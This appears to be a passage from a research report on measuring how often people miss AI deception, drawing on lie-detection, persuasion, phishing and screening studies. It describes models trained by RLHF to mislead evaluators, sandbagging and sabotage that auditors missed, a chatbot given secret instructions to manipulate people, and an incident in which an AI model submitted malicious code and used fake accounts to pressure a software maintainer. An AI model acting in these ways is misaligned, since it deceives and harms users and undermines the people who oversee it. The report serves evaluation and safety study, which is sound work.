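| Accurate detector | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Poor detector | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the accurate detector would have done better to copy it. They resisted its accusations more than its verdicts of truth. On a 100-point scale, participants in the two groups gave ratings that were on average 19 points closer to truth than the detector's when it said "lie", but only 5 points closer to lie when it said "truth". The more confident the accusation, the further their ratings were from it. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because a person who ignores the detector and answers near the middle will be furthest from its most extreme verdicts. But that should apply equally to confident verdicts of truth, and people's disagreement with those didn't grow with confidence.

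Loconte and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar and overrate their own skill. Participants who thought they were better than the detector did disagree with it more. The study had no group without a detector, so it cannot show how much the accurate detector helped. The liars were people, and a judge might be less reluctant to accuse a chatbot.

Advice doesn't always lose value this way. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a person had written, then saw an estimate from GPT-4, another student or a linguist. The students improved mainly when the advice was good and they followed it. The paper also cites an experiment on fake videos in which people who saw a model's prediction did better than both unaided people and the model. A likely explanation, from a review cited by Loconte and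 colleagues, is that combining people with AI tends to help where people are better than the AI and to hurt where they are worse. People are poor at detecting lies in text, so their corrections tend to make a good detector's judgments less accurate.

Lie detectors can also be fooled. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded lies that a detector had caught with high confidence, and the detector then caught only 9% of them. A developer that plans to give users a detector should therefore measure how often users with the detector miss lies that a model has tailored to evade it.

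### Training that makes errors harder to spot

Experts' miss rate can rise even if the experts stay the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and train the first to score well with it. The first model may learn to make its answers look correct without making them correct.

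The researchers tested this with 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students experienced in programming. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story. The programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
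|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, but they became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing more believable evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. It is debatable whether this is deception, because it depends on whether a high training score counts as the model's aim. For a release decision, it matters that people accepted 18 to 24 percentage points more errors from a model that was hardly more capable.

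Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that scored the answers was never given the story. The model being trained therefore mostly had no way to answer correctly and could improve only by sounding right. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

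The critics repaired only the version that used general chatbot ratings, and they did not repeat the tests with people. They also thought the faults were less likely to explain most of the effect for programs, where training cut off about a third of the problems. In a reply included in the critique's version on the online forum LessWrong, the original authors defended the set-up as realistic, since many companies shorten texts to save computing power and real evaluators can't read every long document. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

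The human results hold despite this criticism, because people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. It is still uncertain how often a properly run training process would produce such a model. A developer should therefore repeat the human test after any further training, even if the model's other scores have not changed.

### Five groups whose miss rate could count

Whoever sets a threshold based on how often people miss deception has to decide whose misses count. The average user is the obvious choice for a public chatbot, because most of its conversations are with ordinary people. They are easy to recruit, and different companies could test similar samples and compare results. But an average depends on who uses the product, may differ between countries, and doesn't show how the misses are spread among users.

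A developer might instead test the **most easily deceived users**. They are likely to suffer a large share of the harm, and someone using a model to commit fraud can seek them out. But they are hard to identify. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large study in which fake voices fooled older listeners more easily than younger ones, and people who worked with information technology had no advantage. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people also judged voices, and those who rated their computer skills at the highest level had a median accuracy of about 72%, compared with about 67% at every other level. In text conversations, however, Jones and Bergen found no trait that reliably predicted who would mistake a machine for a person. A company could therefore recruit older people to test its voice product but have little idea whom to recruit for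 its chatbot. A threshold based on these users might also be too strict to be useful, since one can always find a small enough group that misses nearly everything.

For a tool sold to doctors, lawyers or programmers, the natural group to test is **domain professionals**. They know more of the facts that, in Levine's account, expose most lies, and they tend to have records to check and a reason to check them. This advantage may disappear outside their own field, and even within it, the programmers tested by Wen and colleagues accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the trained model wrote. A company that tests only experienced professionals will also learn little about the trainees who use the same tool.

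The **developer's own reviewers** have the best access. They can read logs that customers don't see, they know how earlier models behaved, and they can stop a release. But they work for a company that profits from a low miss rate, and they may overlook faults they have grown used to. Even after a perfect review before release, they wouldn't be present when the model misleads a customer a month later.

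**Specialist auditors** from outside the company have less reason to want a particular answer. If they can't find a fault after weeks of work, a developer would be unwise to assume that a customer will. But they are scarce and slow. The auditors of the five models in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours. Their success is also little evidence that users would detect deception, because an auditor may need a thousand conversations to show that a model is deceptive and a customer has only one.

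Auditors and reviewers usually check whether a model has a hidden fault, while users and professionals decide whether to believe a particular answer. A company that reported a single "expert miss rate" for both tasks would combine two unrelated measurements.

### What an average hides

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users miss 30% of its deceptions and the other 10% miss 80%. If everyone uses it equally, the average miss rate is:

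0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 27% + 8% = 35%

A company that allows users to miss up to 40% of deceptions would release the model, even though one user in ten misses twice that share. Those users would account for about 23% of all missed deceptions (8 of every 35).

An average can improve while the people at greatest risk become worse off. The table compares that model with a possible successor and shows what happens if the easily deceived users talk to the chatbot three times as much as everyone else.

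| Situation | Most users miss | Easily deceived users miss | Their share of conversations | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, equal use | 30% | 80% | 10% | 35% |
| Successor, equal use | 25% | 95% | 10% | 32% |
| First model, heavier use by the easily deceived | 30% | 80% | 25% | 42.5% |

The successor would look like an improvement. In the last row, the same people and the same model fail the 40% limit only because a different group accounts for more of the conversations. A developer therefore needs to know who uses a model, and how much, before it can calculate an average for its users from a test with volunteers.

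A random sample may include too few easily deceived people to reveal the problem. In a test with 200 people, about 20 would belong to this group. If each judged one deceptive case and 16 of the 20 missed it, the group's real miss rate could be from about 58% to 92%. To narrow that range, the company would need to deliberately recruit more people from the group.

Picking out the worst performers on a single test doesn't reliably identify the people who are easiest to deceive. Imagine 100 people who all have a true miss rate of 30% and who each judge ten deceptive cases. Through bad luck alone, the worst ten will miss about 56% of their cases. To find out whether some people really are easier to deceive, researchers have to test the same people again on new cases, or choose the group beforehand by a trait such as age.

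### The person between the deception and the harm

A sensible rule is to measure the detection rate of the person who, in a given deployment, could still prevent the harm by noticing the deception. If a chatbot recommends a bad loan, that person is the customer who is about to sign. If an AI agent writes code for a hospital, it is the engineer who approves the change, because the patients never see the code. If a model hides its abilities during safety tests, it is the auditor whose report determines whether the company releases the model.

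The rule settles some disputes about the five groups. A company can't defend a public chatbot by citing its auditors' low miss rate on individual lies, because no auditor reads the customer's conversation. The company also doesn't need to show that pensioners can find faults in code that only engineers will handle. The rule also determines the test conditions. An engineer who has five minutes to approve a change at work should have five minutes in the test, with the same tools and about the same number of other changes waiting. The 90 minutes and unlimited computing power that Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors would be far too generous for most workplaces.

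Companies could exploit the rule by naming a reviewer who does little checking. A bank might say that an employee checks all its chatbot's advice, even though that employee approves hundreds of answers an hour. Tests should use the person who actually checks the answers, working at the usual speed. If nobody checks before the harm occurs, as when an agent sends money without approval, the miss rate is effectively 100%. The developer then has to rely on something other than human detection, such as limits on what the agent can do.

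A deception often has to get past more than one person. Suppose a user misses 40% of a model's deceptions and a reviewer misses 50%. If their misses were unrelated, 20% would get past both, but if the reviewer missed everything that fooled the user, 40% would. The sabotage experiment suggests that such overlap can be large. Between three and six people audited each sabotaged record, and individual audits missed 74% of the acts of sabotage on average. If the misses had been unrelated, about a quarter of the acts would have escaped every auditor, but 16 of the 33 (48%) did, because some were hard for everyone to detect. A developer that relies on two layers of review therefore has to test them together on the same deceptions.

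The rule is hardest to apply when one model has many kinds of user. The same model may answer teenagers' questions in a free app, draft contracts for a law firm and run experiments inside the company that built it. A single miss rate for all of them would repeat the problem with averages. It makes more sense to test each use with the people who guard against harm in it, and to decide on each use separately. If lawyers pass and app users fail, the company can sell the contract tool and hold back the app, or stop the app from giving the kind of advice that deceived people.

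This works only where the company controls who uses each product. Anyone can open a free app, including people who are easily deceived, so the company has to count their miss rate there as well as the average. Critics could keep dividing users into smaller groups until one fails, so the company and its reviewers would have to agree on the groups before the test and make each large enough to measure. A company that lets people download the model gives up control over who uses it. It can't know whether a law firm or a fraudster will run the model, so it would have to assume that the only person in a position to catch the deception before it causes harm may be a member of the public who doesn't know that an AI is involved.

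## Trials that measure changed beliefs and choices

Some researchers measure what people believe and do instead of what they notice, because noticing deception doesn't always prevent harm. For example, a customer who notices that a chatbot is pushing an expensive loan may still sign for it, while one who doesn't notice may turn it down because she never wanted to borrow. A detection test counts the first customer as a success and the second as a failure, although only the first has lost money. To measure beliefs and choices, researchers record people's views before and after a conversation with an AI, give them a chance to act on those views, and compare them with people who got their information some other way.

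Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in people's beliefs and choices in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Of their 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

### From a first opinion to a final choice

Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country. Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the scale ran from opposing a national policy to supporting it. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with more drawbacks.

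The researchers then randomly split the participants into three groups of about equal size. The control group read flip cards with short arguments slanted towards one option. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one option. In the "explicit steering" group, Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" group, its instructions listed no tactics and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant. Even the non-explicit version was not fully honest, because participants didn't know that the chatbot had instructions to promote one option.

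Participants then gave their view again. Those who had initially opposed the promoted option counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who had been neutral or in favour counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80.

In the last step, participants could act on their views. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen split, in a simulated market that might double or halve that dollar. In health, they could ask for an adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so only at the end.

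Some of these actions may not be signs of manipulation. A cautious person might ask for an adviser to check what the chatbot said. In finance, people staked the dollar on their own final split, whichever fund it favoured, so a participant who resisted the chatbot could still count as having acted.

### What the odds ratios show

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance studies, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 who could have flipped did not. With the flip cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not. The odds ratio is therefore:

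(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 1.87 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 3.44

The odds ratio was 3.44, where 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. With the chatbot, 65% of people flipped, compared with 35% with the cards, so people were about 1.85 times as likely to flip with the chatbot, not 3.44 times.

The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts, and the odds ratios compared with the cards. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that could easily be due to chance, after allowing for the number of tests.

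| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25* | 1.25* |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
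| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16* | 1.20* |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04* |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79* | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05* | 1.07* |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02* | 1.16* |

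Gemini had its largest effects in finance and smaller ones on policy. In both areas, it changed beliefs more than actions. In health, explicit steering raised only the share of people who reversed their preference. Non-explicit steering backfired, since fewer people strengthened their preference after talking with the chatbot than after reading the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons for the health result. They wrote the health cards as reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and these reviews may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search summaries on the other cards. Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may also have made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants in the health studies rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other studies did.

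The odds ratio depends heavily on the choice of control. Under explicit steering, the share of people whose view strengthened was highest in health (59%) and lowest in finance (49%), yet the odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. This is because the control cards persuaded many people in health but few in finance. A developer could therefore lower its model's odds ratio by writing more persuasive control cards.

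No group talked with a neutral chatbot, so the odds ratios combine the effect of manipulation with the effect of being able to question a well-informed chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that finance participants may have understood the funds better after a conversation. Comparing the two steered groups comes closer to isolating the effect of the manipulative tactics, and those groups differed significantly on only 3 of the 12 outcomes: strengthened views in finance and both belief measures in health.

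### Counting manipulative tactics

The researchers also measured how often Gemini used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and blaming an outside group. Another AI model read the chatbot's responses in the policy conversations and found at least one tactic in 30.3% of them under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

Both rates are rough. The AI judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched the human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set with many borderline cases. Experts who looked at some of those cases agreed with the AI judge slightly more often than with the raters. The cue rate is also not a rate of deception, because an appeal to guilt can rest on a true fact and the list has no entry for a false statistic.

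Gemini used cues in more than three times as many responses under explicit steering, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two steered groups. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. No cue had a significant association with what people did afterwards. These correlations don't establish that appeals to fear make people less likely to change their beliefs, because the chatbot may have used them when a participant was already resisting. But because the correlations are so mixed, a developer can't replace the human trial with an automated count of cues, which would be far cheaper.

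### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's table, although its text gives a slightly different count. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to sign, pay or ask for an adviser, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

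These tests pooled the chatbot groups with the people who read cards, so they show that Indian participants acted more readily in general. They don't show that AI manipulates people in India more effectively. To find out whether the chatbot had a larger effect in one country than another, the researchers would have to compare the odds ratios across countries. The policies and funds also differed between India and the other two countries. A developer that has tested only British participants still has little basis for predicting results in India, because the starting rates or the chatbot's added effect could differ there.

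### Persuasion and accuracy

A larger study from the UK AI Security Institute may help explain why manipulative tactics had so little effect. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and tailoring arguments to the individual had only small effects. A model's size mattered less than how its developers had trained and instructed it. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive.

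The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of those claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This does not prove that the false claims persuaded people, since a model made to produce more facts may run out of true ones. But it exposes a weakness in trials that record only whether people changed their minds, because they count a participant persuaded by ten true facts the same as one persuaded by ten invented ones. Only the second was deceived, and only if the model invented the facts in order to persuade. A developer that wants to learn about deception from an outcome trial therefore has to check the model's claims as well.

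### The release of Gemini 3 Pro

A smaller trial contributed to a release decision before the nine studies appeared. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 read cards. The researchers measured belief change, petition signing and donations.

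Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had a larger effect than the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results "did not near alert thresholds". Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's capability threshold for manipulation, which concerns changing beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. The model had not reached the company's other thresholds either, and the company judged it acceptable to release.

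The manipulation section of the report gives no number for the alert threshold, so outsiders cannot check how far below it the model was. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and that this was below the alert threshold. If the threshold is an odds ratio on the same measure, it must be higher than 3.6. But in the nine studies, Gemini 3 Pro reached 4.76 in finance, with a 95% interval of 3.65 to 6.21, and outsiders cannot tell whether that result would have triggered the alert.

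By August 2026, the published result had become less informative. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) says that the model had some ability to influence people's beliefs and behaviour but stayed below the alert threshold, and it gives no odds ratio. It also says that testing environments "may under-elicit capabilities", so a model might manipulate people more effectively outside the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro.

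In the Gemini 3 Pro trial, the researchers elicited manipulation by giving the chatbot instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues got larger gains in persuasiveness from training than from instructions, so someone able to retrain a model might make it considerably more persuasive than this kind of trial would suggest.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal risk

A difference between two groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A small trial can easily miss a real difference. In the policy studies, 14.7% of participants donated under explicit steering, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards. The difference was not significant, and its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 5.3 percentage points. Even with about 2,400 people, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had no effect or produced five extra donors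 in every hundred.

Comparing two models has the same problem. Suppose 100 of 200 people change their minds after talking with an old model, and 110 of another 200 do so after talking with a new one. The increase of five percentage points is not statistically significant, and the true difference could be between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 15. If a million people had similar conversations with the new model, a rise at the top of that range would mean that nearly 150,000 more of them changed their minds than would have with the old one.

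A developer that wants evidence that two models have the same effect has to decide before the trial how large an increase it would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Ruling out a rise of three percentage points would take about 3,400 people per model. That figure assumes that half the people change their minds with either model. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of success if the models are equal, and a 5% risk of passing a model that is three points worse.

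Even a perfect measurement showing that the models persuade equally well when they try would leave out how often they try. The same Google DeepMind report found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade a simulated user and when only helping one decide. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found a larger gap on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in 35% of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused. If both models changed the same share of minds per attempt, Gemini 3 Pro would change well over twice as many minds on those topics for the same number of requests.

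Google DeepMind cites outside testers who had sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful responses. FAR.AI directly instructed models to persuade users of a harmful position, which may explain why its findings differ. A person who wanted to misuse the model would presumably ask directly too.

### Comparing what people notice with what they do

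Detection tests and outcome trials give different results for people who notice manipulation but go along with it, and for people who miss it but don't change their beliefs or choices.

| | Changed belief or choice | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed** | A shopper sees that the chatbot is promoting a book and buys it anyway. The detection test counts a success, the outcome trial an effect. | A shopper sees the promotion and ignores it. Neither measure counts a failure. |
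| **Did not notice** | A shopper takes the promotion for neutral advice and buys the book. Both measures count a failure. | A shopper misses the promotion but buys the book she came for. The detection test counts a miss, the outcome trial no effect. |

Deception mostly harms people who change their beliefs or choices without noticing that they were deceived. To count them, researchers have to measure both detection and change in the same people, because separate totals don't give the overlap. If 40% of users fail to notice the deception and 50% end up with the belief or choice the model promoted, the share in both groups could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

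Without that comparison, a threshold based on the miss rate can favour the more harmful chatbot, as the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows. When the chatbot promoted books openly, 61.2% of customers chose a sponsored book and 22.3% noticed steering, so at least 38.9% chose one without noticing. When it concealed the promotion, the figures were 40.7% and 14.6%, so between 26.1% and 40.7% chose one without noticing. Open promotion had the lower miss rate (78%, against 85%), but more customers very probably chose a sponsored book under it without noticing the steering.

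Some of these customers would have picked a sponsored title anyway, so an outcome trial needs a control group. In the finance studies, more than a third of the people who could switch did so after reading cards. The trial can estimate how many more people switched because of the chatbot, but it can't identify which of them would not have switched without it.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision, but not whether they had noticed any steering. On a five-point scale, the average answer under explicit steering was 3.8 in finance, 3.5 on policy and 3.0 in health. Finance participants, whose beliefs moved furthest compared with the control group, were also the most trusting. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who trusted the chatbot were the ones who changed their minds.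 A future trial could easily find out by asking participants about steering after they have made their choices, so that the question doesn't put them on their guard.

### Harm that researchers cannot ethically cause

Researchers can't test a model by having it persuade people to lose their savings or stop taking their medicine. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small bonuses and invented products, and explained the deception at the end with a video and a compulsory quiz. The most a policy participant could give away was $3. The trial can't show whether people would resist harder when a decision could cost them thousands, or whether a skilled manipulator would do better with someone already frightened about money.

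The choices were also not clearly harmful. Gemini promoted the stable fund to some participants and the risky one to others, and a person who moves to a safer investment may be better off. Under the researchers' definition, manipulation has a harmful outcome only if the change goes against the person's interests. The trials measure influence, so the company must judge how much influence would be needed for severe harm.

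Participants had less protection than most people have at home. Researchers in the policy studies barred them from leaving the browser window so that they would not discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. This also stopped them from checking the chatbot's claims elsewhere. In Levine's account, such checking is one of the main ways people catch lies. On the other hand, the researchers measured the effect of one short conversation, immediately afterwards. They did not follow people for weeks to see whether the new beliefs lasted, or test a chatbot that a lonely person had come to rely on. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need study.

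The ethical limit also applied to the model's behaviour, so the researchers could instruct Gemini to behave more adversarially with simulated users than with people. Under explicit steering, 64.5% of its responses to simulated users contained a manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% of its responses to people. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. No human participant faced the chatbot in its most manipulative form, so the odds ratios don't measure how people would have responded to it.

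## Field evidence from workplaces, checkpoints and deployed models

Participants in laboratory studies usually spend a few minutes on one task, and researchers decide how much deception they face. At work, people read emails or approve code for years, and almost everything they see is honest. Some employers and security agencies measure what their staff miss by planting a known number of deceptions. Deceptions by AI systems in real use are harder to count because there is no record of the ones nobody detected.

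### Why people miss rare targets

In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

People miss rare targets partly because their cut-off for flagging changes. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms and fewer correct detections, and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for common or rare targets and attributed most misses of rare ones to wandering thoughts.

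Training and experience don't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and US airport security officers. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, doctors miss perhaps 20% or 30% of cancers in breast cancer screening, and about half of those misses might be due to rarity.

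People can also become good at finding common targets while missing rare ones in the same task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers might likewise catch its usual false claims but overlook a kind of deception it almost never uses.

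Almost all of this evidence comes from visual searches for letters, weapons, tumours or road hazards. Reading a chatbot's answer is a different task, since a false sentence looks the same as a true one. If readers reacted to rarity in the same way, the effect could be large. If the whole rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% came from a stricter cut-off, the cut-off moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would make the even-handed judge described earlier miss about 67% of lies instead of 30%, and wrongly flag about 7% of honest answers instead of 30%.

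Readers might also react in the opposite way. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of what counts as a target when clear examples become rare, so they flag more borderline cases. Cox compares the two effects and examines the role of feedback. Chatbot users seldom get feedback, because few ever learn that they believed a deceptive answer. To predict what happens when deception is rare, a developer would therefore have to test readers at several base rates, rather than multiply a laboratory miss rate by four.

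Telling people to be careful may not help much. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets. These bursts also produced more false alarms.

### Phishing drills and how little people learn

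Phishing emails pretend to be from a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give up a password. Many employers send fake ones to their own staff to see who clicks, and these drills are probably the largest source of repeated measurements of deception at work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed eight months of drills in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The 19,789 employees were each sent one of ten emails about once a month, on subjects such as a password problem or a new dress code. Staff knew the drills took place but not when.

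The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups. Anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a page of training material in four of the groups, and only an error message in the fifth. Across the ten emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

Click rates depended far more on the choice of email than on the training. A message about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8% of recipients, while one about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8%. A message about enrolling for staff benefits, a subject similar to vacation policy, drew clicks from only 7.6%. The organisation could have reported a failure rate of 2% or 31% for much the same workforce, depending on which email it sent.

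In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a phishing email. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, but only 9.8% had done so three or more times. If all employees had been equally likely to click on any given email, the published rates imply that roughly 60–65% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is not much lower, so most of the risk did not come from a small group of gullible people. A modest miss rate for one message also adds up over many messages, and someone who talks with a chatbot every day gives it many more than eight opportunities to deceive them.

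Employees also had to complete a yearly security course, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. More than half of the visits to the training pages that followed a click ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than others assigned interactive training. For the static pages, each extra session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. People who complete several sessions must first have failed several drills, which may explain at least part of that increase.

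Laboratory studies have found larger benefits, perhaps because volunteers spend several minutes on the lesson. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which the improvement from security training had disappeared after four or five months, or in some cases after one month. They also cite two field experiments by Lain and colleagues. In the first, which covered 14,000 employees over 15 months, trained staff failed more drills than untrained staff. In the second, trained staff did no better than people who had only received an email warning them about the consequences of failing again.

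That comparison suggests that training works mostly as a reminder, which may only make people more cautious, as warnings did in the lie-detection experiments described earlier. The hospital drills can't show whether this happened because they didn't measure whether trained employees also ignored more genuine emails. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of misses, since an employee who was too busy to open an email counts as a success even though she detected nothing.

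A developer would therefore need strong evidence before assuming that a short tutorial or a warning label would bring its model's miss rate below a threshold. Ho and colleagues did not test phishing written by AI. An employer could test whether AI makes phishing harder to resist by randomly sending staff either an AI-written or a human-written version of the same message. Both versions would need the same subject, because changing the subject alone can alter the click rate by 29 percentage points.

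### Planted weapons at airports

Security agencies test airport checkpoints in a similar way. Undercover inspectors carry prohibited items through a checkpoint and record how many the staff find. They know how many items they carried, so they can calculate the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests in the United States.

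Covert tests, like elicitation, are meant to show the worst case. The 95% result is the top of the range, and inspectors who know the procedures may hide things better than a passenger who has forgotten a knife. The result therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the weapons ordinary passengers carry get through.

A company could test its reviewers like this by planting deceptive answers among the ordinary ones they check. To estimate a miss rate to within about ten percentage points, it would need around 100 planted answers. If real deceptions occur once in a thousand answers and the company plants its own equally rarely, the reviewers would have to read about 100,000 answers. If it planted one in every ten, they would have to read only 1,000, but they would soon learn to expect deception, and the test would no longer measure how often they miss it when it is rare.

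Some researchers have also planted targets in the hope that finding them more often would keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets, known as catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over double screening, which uses a second reviewer. A company with a limited budget might do better to pay for a second reviewer and plant only enough deceptions to measure performance.

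Covert tests have two limits that matter more for AI than for airports. Inspectors know what guns and bombs look like, but a company can plant only the kinds of deception it has thought of. Paid reviewers can agree in advance to covert tests, so planting deception is easier to justify with them than with customers. A bank that put false loan advice into real conversations to see who noticed would be deceiving the people it was supposed to protect.

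### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI model tried to deceive people who had not agreed to take part in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

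Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, also noticed when he came across the code by chance, and he posted a public warning (Reuters, 2026). Two other users replied with detailed explanations of why he was wrong, but he did not back down. He told Reuters that he had assumed it was a human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him.

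Demir detected the false claims about the code but missed the false identity, and those lies made him more confident that he was dealing with a human.

AISI staff learned of the activity on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after it began. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, but their general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it reported that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

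These events can't provide a miss rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), but not all of those actions were attempts to deceive someone, and the public does not use the model in that configuration. People caught the attempt on the software project, but one detection in one attempt is statistically compatible with a miss rate anywhere from zero to about 97%.

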